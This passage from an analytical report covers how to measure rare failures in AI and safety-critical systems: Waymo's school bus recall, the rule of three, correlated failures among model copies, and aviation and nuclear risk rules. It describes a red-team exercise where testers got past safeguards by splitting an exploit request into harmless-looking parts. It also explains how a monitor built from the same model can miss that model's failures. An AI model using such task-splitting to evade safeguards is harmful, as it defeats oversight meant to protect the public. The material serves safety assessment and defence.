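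One study compared domain randomization with two methods that look for high-regret mazes. The simpler method samples mazes from the usual distribution and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for further practice. The other also makes random edits to the mazes it has kept to produce similar ones.

With domain randomization, the mouse pursued the wrong goal until revealing mazes made up about 10% of training in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. The regret methods usually worked at lower shares. In the corner task, every version of these methods trained the mouse to pursue the right goal when only 1% of mazes were revealing, and some did so with fewer, because they trained it on revealing mazes far more often than those mazes came up by chance.

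Most versions still failed when revealing mazes became rare enough. This happened because the simpler method can't keep a maze it has never drawn, and the standard edits never turned an ordinary maze into a revealing one. With no revealing mazes to draw, the advanced method succeeded only when Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could create them.

Estimating regret was the other difficulty. Nobody knows the best possible return in a maze, so the standard estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved there. A mouse that has never opened more than one of three chests then appears to have no regret. In the key task, this estimate made the advanced method perform worse than domain randomization. When a separate program calculated the true best return, the advanced method learned the right goal in all three tasks at every nonzero share of revealing mazes tested, down to one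 in 100,000.

These are small mazes with a known solution, and the reward in each revealing maze was correct. A developer of a household robot or a car would have neither advantage. The reward may be wrong in the unusual cases that matter, because nobody thought of them when writing it.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, publishes some of the most detailed safety averages for any deployed AI system. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities.

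| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The human benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The any-injury figure also includes a correction for crashes that people don't report to the police.

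These rates are averages over very different situations. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark (15 against an expected 404), but rear-end crashes were only 48% below it (88 against 169). Some city averages are also less reliable than others. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over that distance, and would have none 15% of the time by chance.

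None of these rates counts a car illegally passing a stopped school bus if it hits no one. US drivers generally must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car stopped for a bus and then drove around it, close to students who were getting off.

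Waymo filed a recall that December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how they predicted what other road users would do, and the software then treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, so they drove on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and said it had updated every car by 17 November.

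The incidents continued on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The car's environment includes the staff who answer its queries, so a simulator in which they always answered correctly would have missed this failure.

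In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date Waymo said the fix was complete. Schools documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed, and it keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

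### Can a good average excuse a bad setting?

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks it can't. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe in any specific situation as a careful and competent human driver would be. In the notation of this section, his standard is roughly

max over situations x of { harm(robotaxi, x) − harm(careful driver, x) } ≤ 0

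This resembles minimax regret, with a careful driver in place of the best possible policy. A crash that no careful driver could avoid doesn't count against the car, but safe driving at intersections can't make up for passing stopped school buses. Waymo's published comparison, by contrast, averages over situations and uses the average human driver as its benchmark.

Anyone who divides situations finely enough will find one where the car does worse than a person, so the standard faces the same difficulty as worst-group targets for users. Koopman limits this difficulty by focusing on clear-cut cases that a reasonable driver would easily handle, such as stopping for a bus with flashing red lights.

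Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, defends self-driving cars by the total number of lives they could save. In NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), he agrees that robotaxis must not pass school buses, but points out that impatient human drivers do so hundreds of thousands of times a year, and that a software update can quickly correct a robot. His *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026) adds that about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day. He argues that demanding perfection from machines delays a technology that would save many of those lives.

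Slotkin's main example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, which left traffic signals dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars asked remote staff for help faster than the staff could respond, and some cars blocked intersections. But the fleet got through more than 7,000 dark intersections without a crash. The example supports his point about injuries, but tests of one car at one dark intersection wouldn't reveal the problem, because it came from many cars needing help at once.

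It is hard to tell whether human drivers really are worse than Waymo's cars around school buses. Koopman cites an Austin school official's January count of 24 violations by Waymo, which had about 200 cars in the city. He calculates a rate of 12 violations per 100 cars, against roughly one per 100 for human drivers. But robotaxis drive much more than private cars. Waymo reported more than 4 million miles a week, or about 1,300 miles per car if its fleet was the size of the recalled one. That is perhaps six times what a typical American car covers. Adjusting for distance would shrink Koopman's twelvefold gap to about twofold. Violations per stopped bus encountered would settle the question, but neither side gives that rate.

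Counting total lives gives a strong argument against taking all robotaxis off the road, but Austin's schools asked for much less. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that they wanted Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours and that the company refused. Waymo estimates that its whole fleet prevents one serious-injury crash about every eight days. Austin accounts for about 8% of the fleet's miles, and a pause of four hours each school day would cover 12% of the week. By a rough calculation that assumes the benefit is spread evenly, the pause would lead to one more serious-injury crash about every two and a half years.

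At the pace Koopman describes, Waymo's cars would have illegally passed about 50 buses in a school year, so the pause would have reduced serious injuries overall only if each illegal pass had more than about a 0.8% chance of causing one. The true chance is probably far lower. Austin has issued more than 7,000 citations for passing its buses, and at 0.8% each, those passes would have caused more than 50 serious crashes in one school district. If we count only injuries, Slotkin's side seems to be right even on this narrow question, though the expected numbers are tiny either way.

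Koopman has a better argument, which is about what the average can predict. Most of Waymo's miles came from earlier versions of its software, and the recall report confirms that one update introduced this fault after the fleet had driven 100 million miles. A low crash rate for the old versions is weak evidence about how a new one will perform in a rare setting. Koopman adds that repeated failed fixes cast doubt on the process meant to catch other faults, including ones that would injure people. Slotkin's reply depends on software updates correcting mistakes quickly. If most of the known incidents came after the fix, updates failed to correct this one for at least several months. Waymo's record since March, if it holds up, suggests that a later fix worked.

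Koopman's remedy is to shrink the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a self-driving car is meant to operate. He wanted Waymo to exclude school buses that were loading or unloading until it could show that its cars reliably stop for them. In the meantime, the cars would avoid such buses where possible and shut down safely if they met one. Keeping the cars out of a difficult setting removes the risk, which leaving that setting out of a test would only hide.

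Waymo has since done this for another fault. In November 2026, it recalled 4,488 robotaxis after 11 cases in which cars entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo had no final fix, so it kept its cars off freeways. School buses are harder to avoid because they move around the city, but they follow published timetables, and Koopman notes that since 2016 Austin's schools have had an app that tracks them.

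## Episodes: from a rate per conversation to the risk of a whole deployment

The chance that a Waymo car illegally passes a school bus on any one trip is tiny, but the fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. The risk of a whole deployment depends on both the failure rate per episode and the number of episodes. If each of n independent episodes fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the repetition formula. The expected number of failures is n · p, even if the episodes are not independent.

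Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run a copy of the same AI model overnight to check prescriptions, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given night. The expected number of failures is one per night. If the copies fail independently, at least one fails on 63% of nights, but five or more fail on only about one night in 270. If the copies always fail together, all 1,000 hospitals lose their check on one night in 1,000, and no copy fails on the other nights.

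| | Independent copies | One failure in ten is shared | Copies always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per copy | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected failures per night | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 59% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10^3000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

When harm grows faster than the number of simultaneous failures, the expected number of failures understates the danger of shared failures. One hospital can borrow a pharmacist from its neighbour for a night, but not if 1,000 hospitals need one on the same night. The chance of at least one failure even makes the copies that fail together look about 630 times safer than the independent ones.

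Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when several units fail together because they share a flaw. The middle column follows a simple version of their "beta-factor" model, which splits each unit's failure rate into an independent part and a shared part. Here the shared part is a tenth of the total. Including it barely changes the chance of at least one failure, but all 1,000 copies now fail together about once in 27 years. A hospital network that recorded only whether each night passed without a failure could run for a long time without noticing the difference.

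### What a clean test can show

Those calculations assume that p is known. In practice, a developer often sees no failures in testing and wants to know how large p could still be.

The chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean episodes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than one such test in 20 would come out clean. A rate of 0.1% still allows 100,000 failures in 100 million uses. To show that 100 million uses will produce no more than one failure on average, the developer would need 300 million clean episodes, three times the size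 of the deployment.

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 episodes. If the developer then fixes the fault, the earlier episodes without failures came from a different system, so strictly the count starts again.

The rule also assumes that the test episodes are independent, that they resemble real use and that the tester notices every failure. A judge that catches only half of the failures doubles the limit. If the 3,000 episodes are really 30 scenarios run 100 times each, the system could still fail in nearly 10% of other scenarios.

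Transluce, a research organization that tests AI models, published a mental health evaluation in August 2026 with more than 50,000 simulated conversations. It found almost no cases in which newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide. But the conversations covered 77 versions of models and 157 simulated users, so an even split would give each version about 650 conversations, or about four with each user. If one version had no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.46% on its failure rate. OpenAI's percentages imply that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.46% of them is about 5,500 people. The true rate in ordinary use may be much lower, because Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases, but the number of conversations alone can't establish that it is.

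### Rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993 examined whether testing could show that software was safe enough to control an aircraft. The target is around one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target would take 3 billion hours of testing without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running day and night, it would take about 34 years.

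Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what someone should believe after a long run without failures. Suppose they begin by treating all failure rates λ as equally plausible. After t clean hours, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to e^(−λt), and averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over those rates gives

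chance of s more clean hours = t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. Much greater confidence than this must come from something other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered the usual sources, including a careful development process, experience with similar products and mathematical proof, and concluded that none could justify a claim as strong as the aircraft target.

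Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate at which engineers find bugs, don't remove the need for enormous amounts of testing.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. The US had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

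Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, almost the smaller figure, so a distance that seemed impractical for a test fleet has become possible for a commercial one. But the calculation requires no deaths and a system that doesn't change, and Waymo has updated its software many times over those miles. At 4 million miles a week, reaching the larger figure would take about 42 years. Waymo can already compare its rates of injuries and minor crashes with human drivers' because these are much more common than deaths.

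A chatbot is cheaper to test than a car, so a large developer could run a very large number of simulated conversations. The main difficulties would then be making the conversations realistic and judging them, which gets harder because the number of false alarms grows with the number of conversations. Statistical forecasts of the tail need fewer conversations, but they rely on an assumption about the tail's shape in place of the missing tests.

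### What prior knowledge can add

If most of the confidence has to come from outside the test, an assessor can state that outside knowledge explicitly and calculate with it. Bayesian statistics does this with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test. Few engineers could defend a complete prior, so Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) proposed a more cautious method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The assessor states only the beliefs they can support, and the calculation assumes the worst prior consistent with those beliefs.

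Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, applied this idea to the belief that a program may have no faults at all. Let θ be the probability that it has none. Otherwise, it fails with some unknown probability q on each use. After n clean uses,

chance of m more clean uses = [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n]

The assessor then takes the value of q that makes this chance smallest. With θ at 90%, the results are far better than those that start with no knowledge:

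| Further uses, compared with the test | All rates equally plausible | 90% belief in no faults |
|---|---|---|
| As many again | 50% | at least 97% |
| 100 times as many | 1% | at least 90% |

The bottom-right figure also shows the method's weakness. When a deployment is much longer than the test, the test adds almost nothing to the guarantee, which stays at roughly the 90% the assessor started with. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The number of miles needed there also depends on how strong a prior belief the assessor can justify.

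It seems hard to justify 90% confidence that a language model never fails, since every well-studied model has failed at something. That confidence is more reasonable for a short, fixed program placed around the model, such as one that blocks any payment above $100. A developer could check such a program line by line and then make a much stronger claim about the largest payment than about the model's judgement.

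### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers can also reach very low failure rates by combining several less reliable parts. Suppose two teams each write a program that fails on 0.1% of inputs, and harm occurs only if both fail. If the failures were independent, harm would occur on one input in a million. Testers can measure a 0.1% failure rate fairly easily, and they could calculate the combined rate from it instead of measuring it.

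Butler and Finelli objected that the two programs' independence also needs evidence. To show that the programs almost never fail together, testers would have to run them together for as long as they would test any other system with the same reliability target.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained why independence is unlikely, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Let θ(x) now be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. It measures how difficult the input is. If the teams work separately, the chance that two of their programs both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

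chance that both fail = E[θ(x)²] = (E[θ(x)])² + Var(θ(x))

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even though the teams never communicated. If a tenth of all teams' programs fail on each input in a difficult 1%, and none fail on the other 99%, each program fails on 0.1% of inputs on average. Two programs then fail together on one input in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate independence predicts.

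Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence task, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

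Advocates of the technique objected that the students lacked experience and that a stricter development process would have produced more varied programs. That may be true, but the experiment only had to show that writing programs separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently.

The second program still helped. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs and an average pair failed together on about 13. That is a 54-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 1,900-fold if the programs had failed independently.

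Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods, A and B:

chance that both fail = E[θ_A(x)] · E[θ_B(x)] + Cov(θ_A(x), θ_B(x))

The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Two programs can then do better than independence predicts. So choosing methods with different weaknesses helps more than hiring a second team to use the same method.

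### Many copies of one model

Copies of one AI model share the same weights, not just a specification, so they have the same elicitation probability on any given prompt and differ only in their sampling seeds. The variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula is then the variance of that probability across prompts.

The even model has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt, and the patchy model always fails on 1% of prompts. If a drug company recalls a medicine and 1,000 patients each ask a separate copy of the model the same question about it, the expected number of bad answers is ten for either model. But with the even model, about ten patients get a bad answer, whereas with the patchy model there is a 99% chance that nobody does and a 1% chance that everybody does.

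When users ask about unrelated things, the patchy model's failures are as scattered as the even model's. But many of its copies can fail together when an event gives them the same input at once, such as breaking news or a malicious email that reaches a thousand inboxes. An update can also make many copies fail together without any unusual input, as when one software release gave Waymo's whole fleet the school bus fault. Sending an update to 1% of users first doesn't change the failure rate per copy during that trial, but it limits how many copies can fail together before someone notices.

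Buying from a second company may help less than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. These results fit those of Toups and colleagues on commercial speech and image systems, and suggest that errors won't become less correlated as models improve.

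### Safeguards that share a model

Many developers have a second AI model check the first one's answers. Harm then requires two failures:

chance of harm = P(model fails) × P(monitor misses it, given that the model failed)

The rate at which harmful answers get past a monitor is the rate at which the model gives them, multiplied by the monitor's miss rate on that model's own failures. A standard test may understate this miss rate. If the monitor is a copy of the same model, it may fail to recognize a dangerous dose for the same reason the model recommended it. If the model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and the monitor misses 1% of those, as in the standard test, one answer in 10,000 is harmful and undetected. In the extreme case the monitor misses all of them, and the rate is 1%, the same as with no monitor.

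*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of a related bias. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The paper also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

Developers' own tests sometimes have this overlap. In one hacking test in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, an agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and read a secret code. Because agents sometimes get in another way, a judge model then checked which flaw the agent had used, and the judge was always the same model as the agent. The overlap can affect the results only to a limited extent, because an agent must obtain the secret code to succeed, whatever the judge decides. It would matter more in a test where the judge's opinion was the only evidence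 of success.

A developer can estimate the second factor by collecting real failures of the model and counting how many the monitor catches. This is slow when failures are rare, which is Butler and Finelli's objection again. A monitor with a different design, such as a probe that reads the model's internal activations or a fixed limit on what an agent can do, is more likely to fail on different inputs.

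### Failures that develop during a conversation

So far, an episode has been a single event that goes well or badly. A conversation has many turns, and the risk can change from one to the next. If h_t is the chance that the model first goes wrong at turn t, given that the earlier turns went well, then

chance that all T turns go well = (1 − h_1) · (1 − h_2) · … · (1 − h_T)

A test with single messages estimates only h_1. The Fable 5.1 card reports both kinds of test for conversations about suicide and self-harm, with and without a system prompt (the instructions a developer places before every conversation). The versions with a system prompt are the ones on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot.

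| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Whole conversations, no system prompt | Single messages, claude.ai | Whole conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) | 100% | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) | 100% | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) | 99.82% | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) | 99.91% | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (± 14) | – | – |

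The single-message score is the percentage of answers that didn't facilitate harm. The whole-conversation score is the percentage of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so one poor answer fails the conversation. Fable 5.1's weaknesses included acknowledging that self-harm can bring relief and agreeing with a user's fears about seeking help, but it did so in answers that discouraged self-harm and pointed the user towards human support. The 60% therefore doesn't mean that the model helped someone hurt themselves in the other 40% of conversations.

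Repetition alone probably can't explain the gap either. If every answer had an independent 0.7% chance of failing, a conversation with ten answers would fail about 7% of the time, and it would take 73 answers to reach 40%. The conversations were also harder. Anthropic's experts wrote a character with goals and tactics, and another Claude model played it and tried to steer the conversation gradually towards harm.

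But the reviewers also saw the model's judgement get worse over the course of conversations. Across several topics, Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before finding out what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. That would make h_t rise with t, and running more single-message tests would not reveal it.

The single-message scores are also too close together to help much in choosing a model. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models already scored between 98.6% and 99.3% on such tests. Mythos 5 has the best single-message score in the table and the worst conversation score, but the margins of error on the conversation scores are so wide that chance could explain their order.

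The system prompt clearly improved Fable 5.1's result, from 60% to 94%, a difference larger than the margins of error. Anthropic had revised the prompt before launch to address weaknesses its reviewers had found, so the improvement may be smaller for problems nobody looked for. Transluce, which had special access to test consumer chatbots as well as the developer versions, found that the chatbots were not generally safer, apart from displaying banners with sources of help. It used its own rubrics and tested models from July 2026 or earlier, which did not include Fable 5.1. Still, the increase from 60% to 94% comes from one model, one prompt and one set of conversations, so other products may not improve as much.

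Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. Fable 5.1 has also had a successor since November, announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Harm can also build up across conversations that each look harmless. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, the testers split the task into smaller requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing a flaw or explaining how a type of flaw works. Four of those sessions produced a working attack, and in all four a less capable model supplied the dangerous steps. In one of the four, Fable 5.1 wrote parts of the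 attack in new conversations, where each part looked like a separate, harmless job.

Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results on their own, so Fable 5.1 may have added little. But the count of harmful conversations in this incident would have been zero, because no single conversation contained the attack. To detect this kind of harm, a developer has to follow a user or project across episodes, and may have to look at models from more than one company.

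## How aircraft, nuclear and pollution rules combine averages with worst cases

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and factories had to combine averages with worst cases long before AI developers did. Most of their rules take the worst case over one variable and the average over another.

| Rule | Worst case over | Average over |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: one-in-a-billion limit | Kinds of catastrophic failure | All flights of one aircraft type |
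| Aircraft: no single failure | Single failures | Nothing |
| Nuclear: design-basis accidents | A list of accidents, each with one extra equipment failure | Nothing |
| Nuclear: probabilistic risk assessment | Nothing | Accident sequences, weighted by frequency |
| Radiation: representative person | People, approximately | A year of exposure |
| Air pollution: maximum individual risk | Places where people might live | 70 years of exposure, and the chance of cancer |
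| Industrial protection: failure per demand | Nothing | The time between tests |

### One in a billion, and no single failure

The main US rule on aircraft systems is in the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect that September. Europe's rule is nearly the same. Both set two separate conditions for a catastrophic failure, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. It must be "extremely improbable", and it must not result from a single failure.

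The guidance that accompanies the US rule, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), attaches numbers to the first condition.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
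| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 1 in a billion |

It also defines the average:

average probability per flight hour = (expected occurrences over the working life of all aircraft of the type) / (total hours those aircraft will fly)

Few AI safety claims specify the population, the period and the unit of exposure so completely.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted systems to cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours.

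The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure separately, and the risks add up. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. One kind of failure exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of ever happening in that fleet. If 100 kinds were all at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be nine. Most kinds should be well below the limit, and the FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals.

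The guidance also prevents manufacturers from averaging a brief danger over a long flight. Suppose a fault matters only during landing and has a probability of five in a billion per landing. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that is 0.5 in a billion per hour, which would pass. The FAA instead tells manufacturers to divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight lasts. The result is five in a billion per hour, which fails even with the factor of three that the guidance allows for imprecise data.

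The no-single-failure condition involves no averaging. Engineers must assume that any one component fails during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and show that the aircraft survives. If one part's failure alone would destroy the aircraft, the design is unacceptable, even if that part fails only once in a trillion hours and so easily meets the numerical limit. The condition exists because an estimate of one in a trillion could be wrong by a large factor, and a design with a backup depends less on that estimate.

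Several failures count as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent, so the failures of two computers that share a power supply may count as a single failure. The worst case still covers only a limited set of failures. Engineers may leave out a failure that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but they aren't allowed to justify this with a probability calculation. Other rules cover some dangers that no backup can fully remove, such as an engine throwing out broken fan blades.

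These rules also depend on rating severity correctly. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function that could push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. Boeing had rated unwanted activation as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct it. The no-single-failure condition therefore didn't apply. The function activated wrongly in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

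### A flight that already carries a hidden fault

The average risk across a fleet can be acceptable even when a few flights are very dangerous. Suppose a backup valve has failed unnoticed on one flight in 1,000, and the main valve fails once per million hours. If losing both valves is catastrophic, the average risk of catastrophe is one in a billion per hour, which is acceptable. But on a flight whose backup has failed, the risk is one in a million per hour, 1,000 times the average.

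Engineers call this the specific risk, as opposed to the average risk. Different parts of the industry handled it differently, so the FAA (2006) asked an advisory committee to propose a common approach. The committee's working group reported in 2010 that the limits on risk after a hidden fault had varied by project, from one in 1,000 to one in a million.

The 2024 rule covers catastrophes that take two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding protection is impractical. Once a hidden fault exists, the risk of catastrophe per hour must be no more than about one in 100,000, and the combined probability of the hidden faults must not exceed one in 1,000. These limits apply in addition to the one-in-a-billion average. The four designs below all have that average.

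| Chance that the backup has already failed | Hourly chance that the main part fails | Result under the 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | Fails: hidden fault too common |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | Passes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Passes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Fails: too dangerous once the fault exists |

The values in the first column depend on how often parts are inspected. If a valve fails unnoticed once per million hours on average, checking it every 1,000 hours keeps the chance of a hidden fault to at most one in 1,000. Checking it every 10,000 hours would let that chance reach one in 100.

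Some in the industry did not want these limits, and the working group recorded seven dissenting opinions on hidden faults. In its report, the group said the rules would be clearer and more consistent but identified no measurable safety benefit. According to the FAA's *Transport Airplane and Engine (TAE) Issues Area Meeting Minutes* (2008), representatives of Boeing and GE Aviation also questioned whether manufacturers should have to calculate a numerical risk for flights that take off with equipment known to be broken. An FAA official replied that the proposal only set out how those who chose to calculate the risk should do so.

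The best argument against a strict limit is that it can add risk elsewhere. Frequent inspections may mean dismantling complicated equipment beside the runway, where mechanics are more likely to make mistakes. The FAA accepts this argument and allows longer intervals for some hidden faults when the work is safer in a workshop. It originally proposed applying the one-in-1,000 limit to every significant hidden fault. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would include faults that are dangerous only in combination with several others. The FAA then moved the general limit into its guidance and kept it as law only for the two-failure case.

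The FAA argued for regulating specific risk because hidden faults had contributed to accidents and the old rules would have allowed more such designs. Passengers also have a reason to prefer the stricter rule, since each of them is on one particular aircraft, whose risk can be higher than the average across flights.

### Why software has a development standard and no failure rate

Records from thousands of similar valves show how often a valve wears out, but software doesn't wear out. A bug is in every copy from the first flight and takes effect whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. The FAA classes such a mistake as an "error", which may cause a failure but isn't one itself.

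Engineers can find the errors in a simple device by testing everything it can do. A complex system has too many possible states for that, and testing can't demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. The FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", a set of controls on how engineers write requirements, build the system and check it. The controls are stricter when a malfunction would have worse consequences.

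The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178. At its strictest level, developers must trace every requirement to the code and to a test. They must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, if a program extends the brakes when the wheels are down and the aircraft is slow, the tests must vary each condition separately. These checks don't produce a probability, so the one-in-a-billion calculation mostly covers hardware and other things that fail at measurable rates.

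That is a serious gap in the number, and the evidence that development assurance fills it is indirect, since the FAA points to the good safety record of aircraft built this way. The FAA also assigns no probability to pilot errors, because it considers such estimates infeasible. The analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly if a warning is easy to recognize and the workload is reasonable, which is the kind of assumption that failed on the 737 MAX.

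### Nuclear power: a list of accidents and a sum over sequences

Nuclear regulators began with worst cases. A plant must withstand a fixed list of design-basis accidents, such as the sudden break of its largest cooling pipe. Under the single-failure criterion, engineers must also assume that the piece of safety equipment whose loss would do the most harm fails at the same time. In the US, the calculated temperature of the fuel's metal casing must still stay below about 1,204 °C after a loss of coolant.

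This method doesn't require estimating how often a large pipe breaks, but it misses accidents that start small and get worse through several failures. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.

Probabilistic risk assessment follows such chains. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, then draw an event tree that branches each time a safeguard works or fails. Fault trees break each safeguard's failure down into the failures of its parts. For each path through the tree,

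frequency of the path = frequency of the starting event × chance that each safeguard fails, given what has already gone wrong

If a certain leak happens once in 100 years and all the pumps that could replace the water fail together one time in 1,000, that path leads to core damage once in 100,000 years. Adding up the paths gives the plant's total frequency of core damage. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), the US nuclear regulator has a standardized model of this kind for every operating plant.

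The first large assessment, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, attributed more of the risk to small leaks and ordinary disturbances than to the large pipe break that designers had focused on. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later supported this finding.

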